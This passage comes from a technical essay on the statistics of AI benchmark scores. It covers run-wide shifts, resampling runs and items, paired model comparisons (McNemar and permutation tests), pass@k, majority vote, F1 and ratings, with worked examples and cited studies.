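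Andersen and Sidenius also let the amount recovered from each defaulting borrower depend on the economy, since recoveries tend to be low in years with many defaults. Benchmarks with partial credit can be modeled the same way, because a bad run may lower the marks for partly correct answers as well as the number of full solutions. For each condition, the program then convolves the items' whole distributions of marks.

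The number of convolutions multiplies when several independent conditions vary at once. Three conditions with fifty values each would require 125,000. Andersen and Sidenius likewise stress that the method is efficient only when a few shared factors explain the dependence.

### Resampling whole runs

An evaluator who doesn't know the conditions can resample whole runs instead. Each draw picks one recorded run and keeps all its results, which preserves any shift they share. The runs are now the independent groups, so the distribution of the average of *k* new runs comes from the *k*-fold convolution of the distribution of run totals.

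Items J to M have run totals of 4, 0, 4 and 0. The average of four new runs has a variance of 1 under whole-run resampling and 0.25 under item-by-item resampling. The probability that the model fails every item in all four runs is 1/16 under whole-run resampling and 1/65,536 under item-by-item resampling.

Five runs again allow only 126 distinct multisets (selections in which order doesn't matter and runs can repeat), so the exact calculation is easy. Suppose five runs of the 100-item benchmark produce 42, 46, 50, 54 and 58 successes. Of the 3,125 equally likely ordered resamples, 56 have an average of 44.4% or less and 126 have an average of 45.2% or less. The exact 95% percentile interval for the average is therefore 45.2% to 54.8%.

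This interval preserves the correlation but is too narrow. The five totals have a variance of 40 when the evaluator divides by *k* − 1, which is almost exactly the true value, but the bootstrap implicitly divides by *k*, which gives 32. It also ignores the error in estimating a variance from only five totals. If run totals are roughly normal, intervals built this way cover the expected score only about 85% of the time.

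A Student-t interval corrects both problems. Its multiplier for five runs is 2.78, which gives 50 ± 7.9 points here. It needs no resampling, and it accounts for run-wide shifts because the run totals already include them.

Whole-run resampling is less useful for predicting a single new run. With five recorded runs, it can produce at most five different scores, none above the highest or below the lowest recorded score. Convolving within conditions can assign probabilities to scores that haven't occurred, but it requires assuming a model of the shift.

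### Redrawing runs and items together

If the error bar should cover new items as well as new runs, the evaluator can redraw both. The same drawn runs apply to every drawn item, so the items in a resample are independent only when the selection of runs is held fixed.

To compute the distribution exactly, the evaluator therefore lists every multiset of runs. For each multiset, the evaluator adds up each item's results over the selected runs, counting a run as many times as it appears. Each drawn item contributes one of these *N* sums with equal probability, so the evaluator takes the *N*-fold convolution of their distribution. Finally, the evaluator averages the resulting distributions, weighting each by the probability of its multiset.

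Two runs of four items make a small example:

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 |
| Items solved | 3 | 1 |

There are three possible selections of runs:

| Runs drawn | Probability | Items solved per run, after redrawing items | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 twice | 0.25 | Binomial(4, 0.75) | 3 | 0.75 |
| One of each | 0.50 | Half of Binomial(8, 0.5) | 2 | 0.50 |
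| Run 2 twice | 0.25 | Binomial(4, 0.25) | 1 | 0.75 |

The average variance within the three selections is 0.625, and the variance between their means is 0.5, for a total of 1.125. Redrawing only the items gives a variance of 0.5, and so does redrawing only the runs. The remaining 0.125 comes from redrawing both at once.

The number of selections grows with the number of runs, just as the number of unordered resamples grew with the number of items. For 500 right-or-wrong items, five runs require 126 fast convolutions, which take well under a second. Ten runs require 92,378 convolutions, or about 20 billion elementary operations, which take perhaps a minute on a laptop. Twenty runs have about 69 billion selections, too many to enumerate. The evaluator can still draw a few thousand selections of runs at random and convolve the items exactly for each, which leaves Monte Carlo error only from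 the choice of runs.

An exact answer to this bootstrap is not automatically a good estimate. Noise in single attempts makes the item averages differ, makes the run totals differ, and enters again when the evaluator redraws both, so the bootstrap counts it about three times. If the shift affects all items about equally, a direct estimate of the variance of the score avoids this:

(variance of item averages)/*N* + (variance of run scores)/*k* − *w*/(*Nk*),

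where *w* is again the average variance between attempts at the same item. The last term removes noise that the first two both contain. For Claude Opus 5.5, Vrdoljak and colleagues report ±4.7 points for the choice of tasks and ±1.9 for repeated runs. Combining them without the subtraction gives ±5.1 points, so allowing for run-wide shifts would widen the task-sampling interval only slightly in this case.

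### Conditions that change during a run

Some conditions last for only part of a run. A server may slow down for an hour, or an agent that works through many items in one session may carry a misunderstanding from one item to the next. In such cases, the evaluator can add the current condition to the recursion. Let *P*ᵢ(*t*, *s*) be the probability that the model has *t* successes after *i* items and that the server is then in state *s*. If *M*(*r*, *s*) is the chance of moving from state *r* to state *s* between items, then

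*P*ᵢ(*t*, *s*) = Σ *M*(*r*, *s*) × [*P*ᵢ₋₁(*t*, *r*) × (1 − *p*ᵢ(*s*)) + *P*ᵢ₋₁(*t* − 1, *r*) × *p*ᵢ(*s*)],

where the sum runs over the possible previous states *r*, and *p*ᵢ(*s*) is the success rate of item *i* in state *s*. Two states take about four times as much work as independent items. If each result depends on the previous one instead, the state is simply whether the model solved the last item.

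The variance depends strongly on how long each state lasts. In the next table, the 100 items again have success rates of 54% in the good state and 46% in the bad state, but the state can switch from one item to the next.

| Chance of switching after each item | Variance of the total | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (run-wide shift) | 40.8 | 6.4 |
| 1% | 33.9 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 26.2 | 5.1 |
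| 50% (independent items) | 25.0 | 5.0 |

A disturbance that lasts about ten items at a time adds only 5% to the variance. Brief faults are therefore a much smaller problem for item-by-item convolution than conditions that last a whole run.

Without any restriction on how items depend on each other, their success rates do little to constrain the spread of the total. If the model solves each of 100 items half the time, the variance could be 2,500, when all the items succeed or fail together, or zero, when the items form pairs of which the model always solves exactly one. A full description needs a probability for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of success and failure, or about 10³⁰ numbers, which is too many to store or to estimate from a few runs.

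Even a simple dependence between items can make the exact calculation hard. Suppose the first *N* − 1 items are independent, each with a 50% success rate and a whole-number weight. The model solves the last item exactly when the weights of the items it has solved add up to a given target. The last item's success rate is then the number of subsets of weights that add up to the target, divided by 2^(*N* − 1). Computing even the average score would therefore solve the subset-counting problem that Bertsimas and Sturt used in their hardness proof. No real benchmark behaves like this, but the example shows why an exact method has to assume some structure, such as independent groups, a few shared conditions or a chain.

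### What a few runs can reveal

To look for a run-wide shift, the evaluator can compare the variance of the run totals with the variance that independent items would produce. If *p̂*ᵢ is the share of item *i*'s *k* attempts that succeeded, the ratio is

(variance of the *k* run totals) ÷ [*k*/(*k* − 1) × Σ *p̂*ᵢ(1 − *p̂*ᵢ)].

The ratio should be close to 1 if attempts at different items are independent, and above 1 if their scores rise and fall together. In the 100-item example, the true ratio is 40.84/25, or 1.63.

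Wang describes both variances as measures of noise between predictions, and prefers the one based on single items. The variance of a few run totals is right on average but much less precise, because it doesn't rely on the answers to each question being independent draws. The evaluator needs to test that independence here, so the less precise estimate is indispensable.

The table shows how far the ratio can differ from 1 by chance when the items are independent. The last column gives the probability that the ratio would exceed this range with the shift in the 100-item example. Both columns assume that run totals are roughly normal.

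| Runs | Middle 95% of ratios if items are independent | Chance of detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 to 3.7 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.12 to 2.8 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.30 to 2.1 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.47 to 1.7 | 39% |
| 60 | 0.67 to 1.4 | 78% |

With five runs, an evaluator would usually miss a shift that raises the variance by 63%. The test is more sensitive on longer benchmarks, where the same shift makes up more of the variance. With 500 items, the variance ratio would be 4.2, and an evaluator would detect the shift in five runs about 70% of the time. But many evaluators record only three to five runs, and with so few, a ratio near 1 is weak evidence against a shift. Checking an assumed shift can take dozens of complete runs, even though computing the distribution for it takes milliseconds.

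Bjarnason and colleagues recorded ten runs per configuration on SWE-bench Verified, which allows a somewhat better check. DeepSWE-preview, using the R2E-Gym software, solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks on a single attempt. It had a 52.9% chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts and a 15.5% chance of solving it all five times. Beta distributions of task success rates fitted to these figures imply a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points between independent runs, and the observed value was 1.5. For Devstral-2 with a simpler agent, the same calculation predicts 1.1 to 1.2 points, and the observed value was 1.1.

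Neither result suggests a run-wide shift, but ten runs are too few to rule one out. The upper 95% limits on the two run variances still allow shifts with standard deviations of roughly 2.4 and 1.6 points, larger than the total independent noise. Bjarnason and colleagues also found no significant departure from normality in the run scores for 11 of 12 configurations. This doesn't rule out a shift either, because the scores would still be normal if the shift varied normally between runs.

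A low ratio can also occur by chance. Claude Fable 5.1, whose run-to-run interval from Vrdoljak and colleagues was suspiciously narrow, has a ratio of about 0.07. A ratio that low is unusual for a single set of five runs, but less surprising as the lowest of seven models' ratios.

Looking at which items vary doesn't identify a shift either. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, repeated one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times and found a standard deviation of 0.94 points on a 100-point index. Of its 32 test points, 15 passed formal verification every time, one never did, and 16 gave mixed results. Independent attempts would produce this pattern, but so would a run-wide shift, because a slightly better or worse run mostly changes the results of items that the model sometimes solves.

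### Excess variability that items don't share

Buran and Čadek (2026) report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially for agents. A Beta-Binomial model fitted the results markedly better than a binomial one on both AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks that require software tools. The rankings of AI models hardly changed (rank correlation of at least 0.995), but the standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

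This might look like evidence of run-wide shifts, but a Beta-Binomial model can describe a different kind of extra variance. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, write out a model that follows this approach, and Buran and Čadek are among them. Their benchmark tests whether language models can rediscover 95 known security vulnerabilities, with four passes by each of ten models. The model first predicts a success rate *p* for each pair of language model and vulnerability from the strength of one and the difficulty of the other. The number of successes then follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which is equivalent to two steps:

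1. Draw the pair's actual success rate once from Beta(*κp*, *κ*(1 − *p*)).
2. Use that rate for all the passes on that pair.

The formula contains no term for the run. Each draw belongs to one item and one model and affects all of that item's passes, so it can't shift different items together in the same pass.

The concentration parameter *κ* sets how far the actual rate can stray from the prediction. If *p* is 0.5 and *κ* is very large, two passes on the same vulnerability give the same result half the time. With *κ* = 1, they do so 75% of the time. The formula from Simecek and colleagues therefore implies that passes agree more when *κ* is smaller, although they describe the effect as the reverse. More agreement also fits their conclusion that repeated passes are more correlated than binomial sampling allows. The Beta-Binomial version predicted better, by 155 points of expected log predictive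 density with a standard error of 21.

This extra variance is harmless for run resampling. It means that a single strength and a single difficulty don't fully predict which items a model can solve. Once each item has its own success rate, attempts at different items are independent and convolution is exact. With *κ* = 1, the run-to-run variance on fixed items is half what the predicted rates would give, because many items are nearly always or nearly never solved. A run-wide shift instead makes run totals vary more than the item success rates imply.

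The same caution applies to AISI's analysis of the assistant benchmark GAIA, where a Beta-Binomial model also fitted better than a binomial one. Success rates clustered at two extremes, with some tasks always solved and others never, which can produce the better fit without any shared shift. A researcher could test for a shift directly by adding a term for each run, shared by all items in that run, and checking whether the fit improves further.

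### How large are shared shifts in practice?

Several recent studies changed a condition for a whole evaluation and measured the effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. If half of all runs used each setup, a run's expected score would shift 3 points above or below the overall mean, which is not much smaller than the shift in the 100-item example.

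The software around a model can affect its score far more. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 146 biology data-analysis problems with three harnesses, meaning the tools, prompts and control software that turn a model into an agent. The model scored 38.4% with a basic harness, 48.1% with Claude Code and 61.7% with one built by the researchers' own company. The best harness raised the score on clustering problems from 33.3% to 65.9%, but on spatial analysis only from 52.9% to 57.4%. An evaluator who models the effect of the harness should therefore estimate success rates separately for each one instead of adding the same number of points to every item.

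Prompt wording also changes scores. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 100 variations of the prompt that preserved its meaning. The variations changed the phrasing of the instructions, the order and labels of answer choices, and the separators between them. The models' score ranges often overlapped so much that choosing a different prompt could have changed their ranking. But not all of the spread comes from the prompts. GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 1, and attempt noise alone could contribute a standard deviation of up to 3.6 points on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. On SimpleQA, each variation also used a different random sample of questions.

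These figures describe differences between chosen setups, not how much scores vary when an evaluator repeats the same setup. An evaluator who wants the score with one harness and one prompt should hold both fixed and leave this variation out of the error bar. If the claim is about the model under any reasonable prompt, the recorded runs have to use different prompts. When all runs share one prompt, its effect is the same in every column of the table, and no resampling scheme can recover it. Resampling also can't recover the effect of a grading model that is too lenient in every run.

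Evaluators can also try to remove the cause of a shift. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the developers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with generous time, processor and memory limits, then choosing settings that didn't affect the final results. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

When a condition is easy to vary, such as the prompt format, an evaluator can choose it at random for each item instead of once per run. In the 100-item example, each item would then get the good or the bad format with equal probability, independently of the other items. The average success rate would still be 50%, but the variance of the total would fall from 40.84 to 25. Convolving the items one by one would again give the exact distribution.

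## What can be computed exactly for model comparisons and other kinds of score?

The difference between two models' scores on the same items is also a sum over items, so convolution can give its exact distribution. Many other published scores are not plain averages, and the difficulty of computing their exact distributions depends mainly on how many totals the evaluator must track.

### Differences on each item

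Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 20 items once, with these results:

| | B solves the item | B fails the item |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the item | 6 | 7 |
| A fails the item | 1 | 6 |

A solves 13 items and B solves 7, so A leads by six items, or 30 percentage points. Subtracting B's result from A's gives 1 on seven items, −1 on one item and 0 on the other twelve. Question resampling draws 20 of these differences with replacement, so the polynomial for A's lead is

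(0.05*u*⁻¹ + 0.6 + 0.35*u*)²⁰.

A program can avoid the negative power by adding 1 to every difference and subtracting 20 from the total. Each draw has a variance of 0.35 + 0.05 − 0.3² = 0.31, so the lead over 20 draws has a variance of 6.2 and a standard deviation of about 2.49 questions, or 12.4 points.

Convolving the two models' separate score distributions gives a different answer. A's total follows Binomial(20, 0.65) and B's follows Binomial(20, 0.35), each with a variance of 4.55. If the totals were independent, their difference would have a variance of 9.1 and a standard deviation of 3.02 items, or 15.1 percentage points. This calculation describes an evaluation in which each model gets its own new set of items, so one model could get an easier test than the other. The models actually take the same test, and items hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

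Pairing matters only when the items vary. If the evaluator keeps the items fixed and redraws attempts, the two models' results are independent unless a run-wide shift affects both. When the results are independent, it is correct to convolve the models' separate Poisson binomial distributions. Hariri and colleagues can add the two models' posterior variances because their uncertainty concerns the given questions. They also recommend not declaring a winner when the models' intervals overlap, which is stricter than necessary. With equal standard errors, two 95% intervals overlap until the scores differ by 3.92 standard errors, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once they differ by 2.77.

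Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use pairing to detect whether a more efficient way of running a model has reduced its accuracy. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions, once normally and once with part of its computation in 8-bit numbers. Accuracy fell from 42.43% to 41.65%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the drop is 0.79 ± 0.86 points, which includes zero. Calculating the interval from the differences on each question gives 0.79 ± 0.37 points, which excludes zero.

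### The exact McNemar test

A bootstrap distribution shows how much A's lead could vary around its observed value. A significance test instead needs a null distribution, which shows how the lead would vary if the models were equally good. For right-or-wrong results, the exact McNemar test uses only the items on which the models disagree. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, so with eight disagreements the number that favour A follows Binomial(8, 0.5). The probability of seven or more is 9/256, or 0.035, and doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.070.

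The two distributions have different centres and spreads:

| Distribution of A's lead | Mean, in items | Variance | Probability that describes the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of the item differences | 6 | 6.2 | 0.013 that A is level or behind |
| Null distribution | 0 | 8 | 0.035 that A leads by at least six |

The exact 95% percentile interval from the bootstrap excludes a tie, even though the two-sided test is not significant at the 5% level. With *b* items that only A solves and *c* that only B solves, the null variance is *b* + *c* and the bootstrap variance is *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*. These are nearly equal when the lead is small compared with the number of items, *N*. For the 8-bit version of Llama, the variances are 2,283 and about 2,281. Wang therefore treats the bootstrap and this test as giving the same answer on large benchmarks.

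The bootstrap is less reliable on small benchmarks. In Arawjo's simulations of paired right-or-wrong results, no bootstrap interval reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items. Arawjo instead recommends the Bonett–Price interval, a normal approximation that adds one imaginary win for each model.

The exact McNemar test has the opposite fault. With eight disagreements, only a split of 8 to 0 gives a two-sided p-value below 0.05, so a test at the 5% level produces a false positive less than 1% of the time. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, study a less strict version, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split in each tail. For a split of 7 to 1, this lowers the p-value from 0.070 to 0.039.

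Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake calculated both tests' false-positive rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a stated level of 5%, the exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p test isn't guaranteed to stay within the stated level, but its highest rate was 4.95%. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% probability, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average and the mid-p test needed 43. Arawjo also recommends the mid-p test, but evaluators still use the exact test. *Maya a1* (2026), for example, uses it in a study of whether a model's choices depend on the order of the options.

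### Swapping results between models

A paired permutation test can handle partial credit and items that contain several predictions, which the McNemar test does not directly cover. Its null hypothesis is that the labels A and B carry no information about the results, so swapping the two models' results on any item produces data as likely as the observed data. Each swap reverses the sign of that item's difference. If every result is either right or wrong, the permutation test has the same null distribution as the exact McNemar test.

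With *N* items there are 2^*N* possible patterns of swaps, so evaluators usually sample a few thousand at random. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) instead computes the distribution exactly, by convolution. The method works for any function of a sum of whole-number differences. In the paper's main example, two programs, A and B, label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, and the difference for a sentence is the number of words A labels correctly minus the number B does.

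Suppose there are three sentences, with differences of 3, 1 and −2. The null distribution of the total is given by

½(*u*³ + *u*⁻³) × ½(*u* + *u*⁻¹) × ½(*u*² + *u*⁻²).

This produces eight equally likely totals: −6, −4, −2, 0, 0, 2, 4 and 6. The observed total is 2, and three of the eight are at least as large, so the one-sided p-value is 3/8.

Zmigrod and colleagues give two algorithms. The first adds one sentence at a time. Each sentence can have at most two of the *G* possible differences, so every step averages two shifted copies of the array, and the total work for *N* sentences grows like *GN*². The second repeatedly splits the sentences in half and merges the halves with an FFT. Its total work grows like *GN* log(*GN*) log *N*.

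Zmigrod and colleagues measured running times at different test-set sizes by simulating the outputs of two taggers. They drew accuracies from a normal distribution that matched the Stanza tagger's results on an English test set, where accuracy averaged 95.4%, and sentence lengths from that test set's distribution, which averaged 12 words. On an Apple M1 Max processor, the FFT algorithm took about 0.1 seconds for 10,000 sentences. This was 3 times as fast as drawing 5,000 random permutations and 10 times as fast as drawing 20,000. The simpler algorithm was also faster than 20,000 permutations for up to about 8,000 sentences. Only three of the 129 language data sets they examined had test sets of more than 6,000 sentences, so the simpler algorithm would usually be enough.

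They knew of no earlier practical exact algorithm for the paired test, but similar methods for related tests are much older. *Hash-augmented adaptive multilevel splitting Monte Carlo algorithm for accurate estimation* (2026) cites two exact methods for comparing two separate samples, one by Hodges from 1958 and one by Streitberg and Röhmel from 1984. *Accurate Computation of Survival Statistics in Genome-wide Studies* (2013) refers to an earlier FFT method by Pagano and Tritchler.

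The same convolution works for repeated runs if the evaluator first averages the attempts at each item. Treating attempts as new items can produce spurious statistical significance. Three identical runs of the 20-item example would turn 7 wins against 1 into 21 against 3 and lower the two-sided p-value from 0.070 to 0.0003 without adding any evidence. Kübler and colleagues therefore average the attempts and then randomly reverse the signs of the item differences.

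Kübler and colleagues applied this test to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 24 attempts at each question from a mathematics and a science benchmark. One modified version lost 43.7 points and another lost 7.0, yet both got a p-value of 0.00001, the smallest possible with 100,000 random permutations. Because the item differences are all multiples of 1/24, an exact calculation for the 228 questions would need an array of at most 10,945 totals, and it could distinguish the two p-values. Kübler and colleagues see no practical need for p-values that small, which is reasonable when an evaluator makes only a few comparisons.

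If several items in a permutation test come from one passage, the evaluator should swap that passage's results as a group and convolve the passage totals.

### What pairing and repetition gain

Wang compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and split the variance of each score difference into a part from the choice of questions and a part from random variation between attempts. The second part was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 recorded answers from each model to each problem, variation between attempts contributed roughly twice as much to the standard error as the choice of questions did.

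This is consistent with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who found that repetition barely narrowed the interval for a single model's score on new programming problems. A single score varies with the choice of questions because some are much harder than others. When the same questions are hard for both models, most of that variation cancels in the difference between their scores, but the random variation in the two models' attempts adds up.

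Wang's data also suggest a rule of thumb. With one attempt per question, the standard error of the difference between two similar models is about the same as that of either score alone, not √2 times as large. This would follow if both models had the same success rate *q* on each question, and *q* varied between questions according to a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution, where *p* is the overall accuracy. The average of *q*(1 − *q*) is then *p*(1 − *p*)/2. Two models contribute twice this amount, so the variance of the difference is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, the same as for a single score. For 500 questions and an accuracy of 70%, a gap of about 4.0 points is significant at the 5% level, compared with 5.7 points for an unpaired comparison.

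Averaging over many attempts can reduce the necessary gap much further. Wang gives these approximate figures for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference, in points | Smallest significant gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 6 | 12 |
| Unpaired, averaged over attempts | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one attempt | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over attempts | 1–2 | 2–4 |

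The gain is even larger for closely related models. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model) and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. The choice of questions contributed only about a sixth as much to the standard error as randomness in the models' attempts did. Averaging results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Wang calculated that 36 attempts per question would reduce the standard error to about a quarter of its original size.

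The balance depends on how the model generates its answers. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what programs do, differences between attempts added more noise than differences between questions at a temperature of 0.8, but less at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures. The rule of thumb works less well on multiple-choice tests when models score close to chance.

Estimates of the variance due to the questions need a correction when they are based on a few runs, because each question's average score still contains random variation. With five attempts per question on MATH500, Wang's uncorrected estimates of this variance had a typical error of 70%, and adding more questions did not reduce the error.

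### Indices of several benchmarks

An index that averages several benchmark scores is still a sum. The evaluator computes each benchmark's distribution, multiplies the possible scores by that benchmark's weight, and convolves the results on a common grid. Suppose an index gives equal weight to benchmarks of 100 and 250 right-or-wrong items. Each item in the first changes the index by 0.5 points and each item in the second by 0.2 points, so a grid of 0.1 points is exact and has 1,001 values. When many benchmarks have sizes that don't fit a convenient common grid, rounding to a fine grid is simpler. The benchmarks must also be independent, so they can't share items or a run-wide shift.

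Equal weights can make an index noisier than its best component. At 50% accuracy, a 10,000-question benchmark has a standard error of 0.5 points and HumanEval has one of 3.9. Their plain average has a standard error of 2.0 points. For comparing two models, Wang suggests dividing the difference on each benchmark by its own standard error to get a score *z*ᵢ, and combining these scores as

Σ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ / √(Σ *w*ᵢ²),

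where the weights *w*ᵢ reflect how much each benchmark matters to the evaluator.

Kübler and colleagues also test whether a model has become worse on any single benchmark, using the largest standardised drop. They simulate its null distribution, but it is easy to calculate exactly without convolution. The largest of several independent drops is below a given value only if all of them are, so the evaluator can multiply the binomial probabilities for the separate benchmarks. One compressed version of Llama had its largest standardised drop on GPQA, where it lost 17 questions and gained 4. The exact p-value across all six benchmarks is about 0.014, and the published simulation gave 0.0136.

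### Pass@k and majority vote

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of several attempts at an item succeeds, averaged over items. Let *m* be the number of attempts that the score allows and *k* the number of recorded runs. If *s* of the *k* attempts succeeded, the usual estimate for the item is

1 − C(*k* − *s*, *m*)/C(*k*, *m*),

which is the share of all selections of *m* recorded attempts that contain at least one success.

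For run resampling, the evaluator first works out the distribution of this estimate for each item. Suppose a model solved an item once in five runs, and the score is pass@2. Five new attempts then give:

| New successes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated pass@2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.328 | 0.410 | 0.205 | 0.051 | 0.007 |

All the estimates are multiples of 1/C(*k*, *m*), here a tenth, so the evaluator can convolve the items on that grid. The hacking challenges that Wei and colleagues studied have 12 recorded attempts each, and C(12, *m*) is at most 924, so their set of 36 tasks needs at most 33,265 grid points. A sum over the *k* + 1 possible numbers of successes gives each item's bootstrap variance exactly, although Hariri and colleagues say that pass@k has no closed-form variance and requires methods such as bootstrapping.

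Exact computation also reproduces the bootstrap's bias. The estimates in the table average 0.36, while the original estimate for this item, which had one success in five, was 0.4. The bootstrap distribution is therefore centred below the published score. An exact calculation also doesn't make pass@k a more stable basis for ranking models. Hariri and colleagues ranked 11 models on four mathematics benchmarks and checked how many runs it took to settle on the ranking from all 80 runs. On one benchmark, pass@k took about 70 runs on average, compared with about 44 for plain averages. On two others, pass@k often failed to settle.

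A majority vote is simpler, because each item's final result is right or wrong. With two possible answers and an odd number *m* of votes, the vote is right with probability

Σ C(*m*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*m* − *j*),

where the sum runs over every *j* above *m*/2. With more possible answers, the program has to add up the probabilities of all the vote counts that make the correct answer the most common, and it needs a rule for ties. Once every item has its own probability, the number of correct votes follows a Poisson binomial distribution.

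These scores can rank models differently from plain averages. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each question on each attempt, while model B always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. B has the higher average score, 50% to A's 10%. With 20 attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, A solves about 88% of the questions and B still solves 50%.

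### F1 and other functions of several totals

F1 is a common score for tasks such as finding every name in a text, where a model can both miss correct answers and give wrong ones. It equals

*T*/(*T* + *E*/2),

where *T* is the number of correct findings and *E* is the number of errors of both kinds. Averaging the F1 of separate items generally gives a different result, so the evaluator needs the joint distribution of *T* and *E*. For a single model, the method for clusters of unequal size also works here. F1 is at most *a* exactly when (1 − *a*)*T* − *aE*/2 is at most zero, and this is a single sum over items.

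The difference between two models' F1 scores depends on four totals. Zmigrod and colleagues extend their permutation test to such cases by convolving arrays with one dimension per total. For *m* totals, the number of entries grows like (*GN*)^*m*. With 1,000 items that each add at most 1 to any total, four dimensions give about 10¹² entries. But two dimensions are enough, because swapping results between the models never changes their combined number of correct findings or their combined number of errors, so one model's two totals determine the other's. The array then has about a million entries.

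Other statistics are harder to simplify. Cohen's kappa for answers in four categories depends on seven totals: the number of agreements, and three free category counts for each of the two sets of labels. With 200 items, an array with an entry for every combination of these totals would have about 10¹⁶ entries.

Hasegawa's tensor-train method can handle up to six sums in some problems of this kind. After the shift and compression described earlier, it adds up the probabilities of all combinations of sums that give a result at least as extreme as the observed one. A correlation depends on five sums, and the table shows how long different methods took to calculate a p-value of about 10⁻⁶ for one from 1,000 observations. The times for the two random methods are estimates of the time needed for an error of about 0.02%.

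| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Saddlepoint approximation | 0.2 seconds |
| Tensor train | 1.4 seconds |
| Importance sampling (random draws that favour extreme results) | 19 seconds |
| Full grid | 90 seconds |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 46 days |

The saddlepoint approximation also starts with an exponential shift, but then approximates the shifted distribution with a smooth curve instead of computing it. In the earlier example of 90 successes on 100 items with 50% success rates, the shift made the probability of 90 successes 0.132. A normal curve with the same mean and variance gives 0.133, so the simplest saddlepoint formula gets the original probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ right to within 1%. More computing time can't reduce this error. With 200 observations in Hasegawa's correlation test, the saddlepoint error was 0.079% and the tensor-train error was 0.009%.

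The tensor-train method failed in 12 of the 22 stress cases, which had 50 to 200 observations and p-values between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹⁰. When the program reports such a failure, Hasegawa recommends switching to the saddlepoint approximation, whose error was at most 6%. On medical data from 442 patients, both methods agreed closely with reference values for 15 correlations. The tensor-train method took at most 5 seconds per test, while plain Monte Carlo would have needed up to 7 days to reach a 1% error.

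None of these tests used benchmark scores. For three or fewer sums, the full grid was faster than the tensor train, so F1 does not need the compression. Hasegawa's program also leaves out frequencies at which the Fourier transform has become negligible. For totals on a regular grid, such as counts of correct answers, the transform repeats instead of decaying, so an evaluator would have to adapt the method before using it on right-or-wrong results.

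### Medians, ratings and fitted curves

The bootstrap distribution of a median can be easy to compute, even though a median is not a function of a few sums. For an odd number of draws, the resampled median is at most *x* exactly when more than half of the draws are at most *x*, and the chance of this is a binomial probability. Scavino Alfaro used a formula of this kind for the quantum computing study. It does not extend directly to the difference between two models' median costs on the same items, because the evaluator must then track both orderings at once.

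Ratings from head-to-head comparisons involve far more totals. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate players from wins and losses, the chance that one AI model beats another depends on the difference between their ratings. If the schedule of comparisons is fixed, the fitted ratings depend only on how many times each AI model won. With 20 AI models, there are 19 free totals, since the last follows from the others, and that is too many for a grid.

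Evaluators therefore bootstrap such ratings, but error bars on single ratings can mislead. Wang criticises Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of human preferences between chatbots, for measuring each model's uncertainty against one fixed reference model. The difference between two similar models can be much more certain than the difference between either model and the reference. An evaluator can avoid this problem by refitting all the ratings in each resample and recording the difference between the two models' ratings.

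A logistic curve of success against task length is easier to handle exactly when the tasks stay fixed, because an ordinary fit then depends on only two totals, the number of successes and the summed lengths of the solved tasks. If the evaluator redraws the tasks, every resample contains a different set of lengths and needs a new fit, so simulation is the practical choice.

Some measures of calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, have a similar problem. *Maya a1* groups answers into ten ranges of confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each. An exact calculation would have to track a separate total for each range. The study instead uses 1,000 bootstrap resamples, or 300 for statistics that take longer to compute. When evaluators use such a bootstrap to compare models on the same items, they should use the same resampled items for every model,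 since drawing items separately for each model would again discard the pairing.
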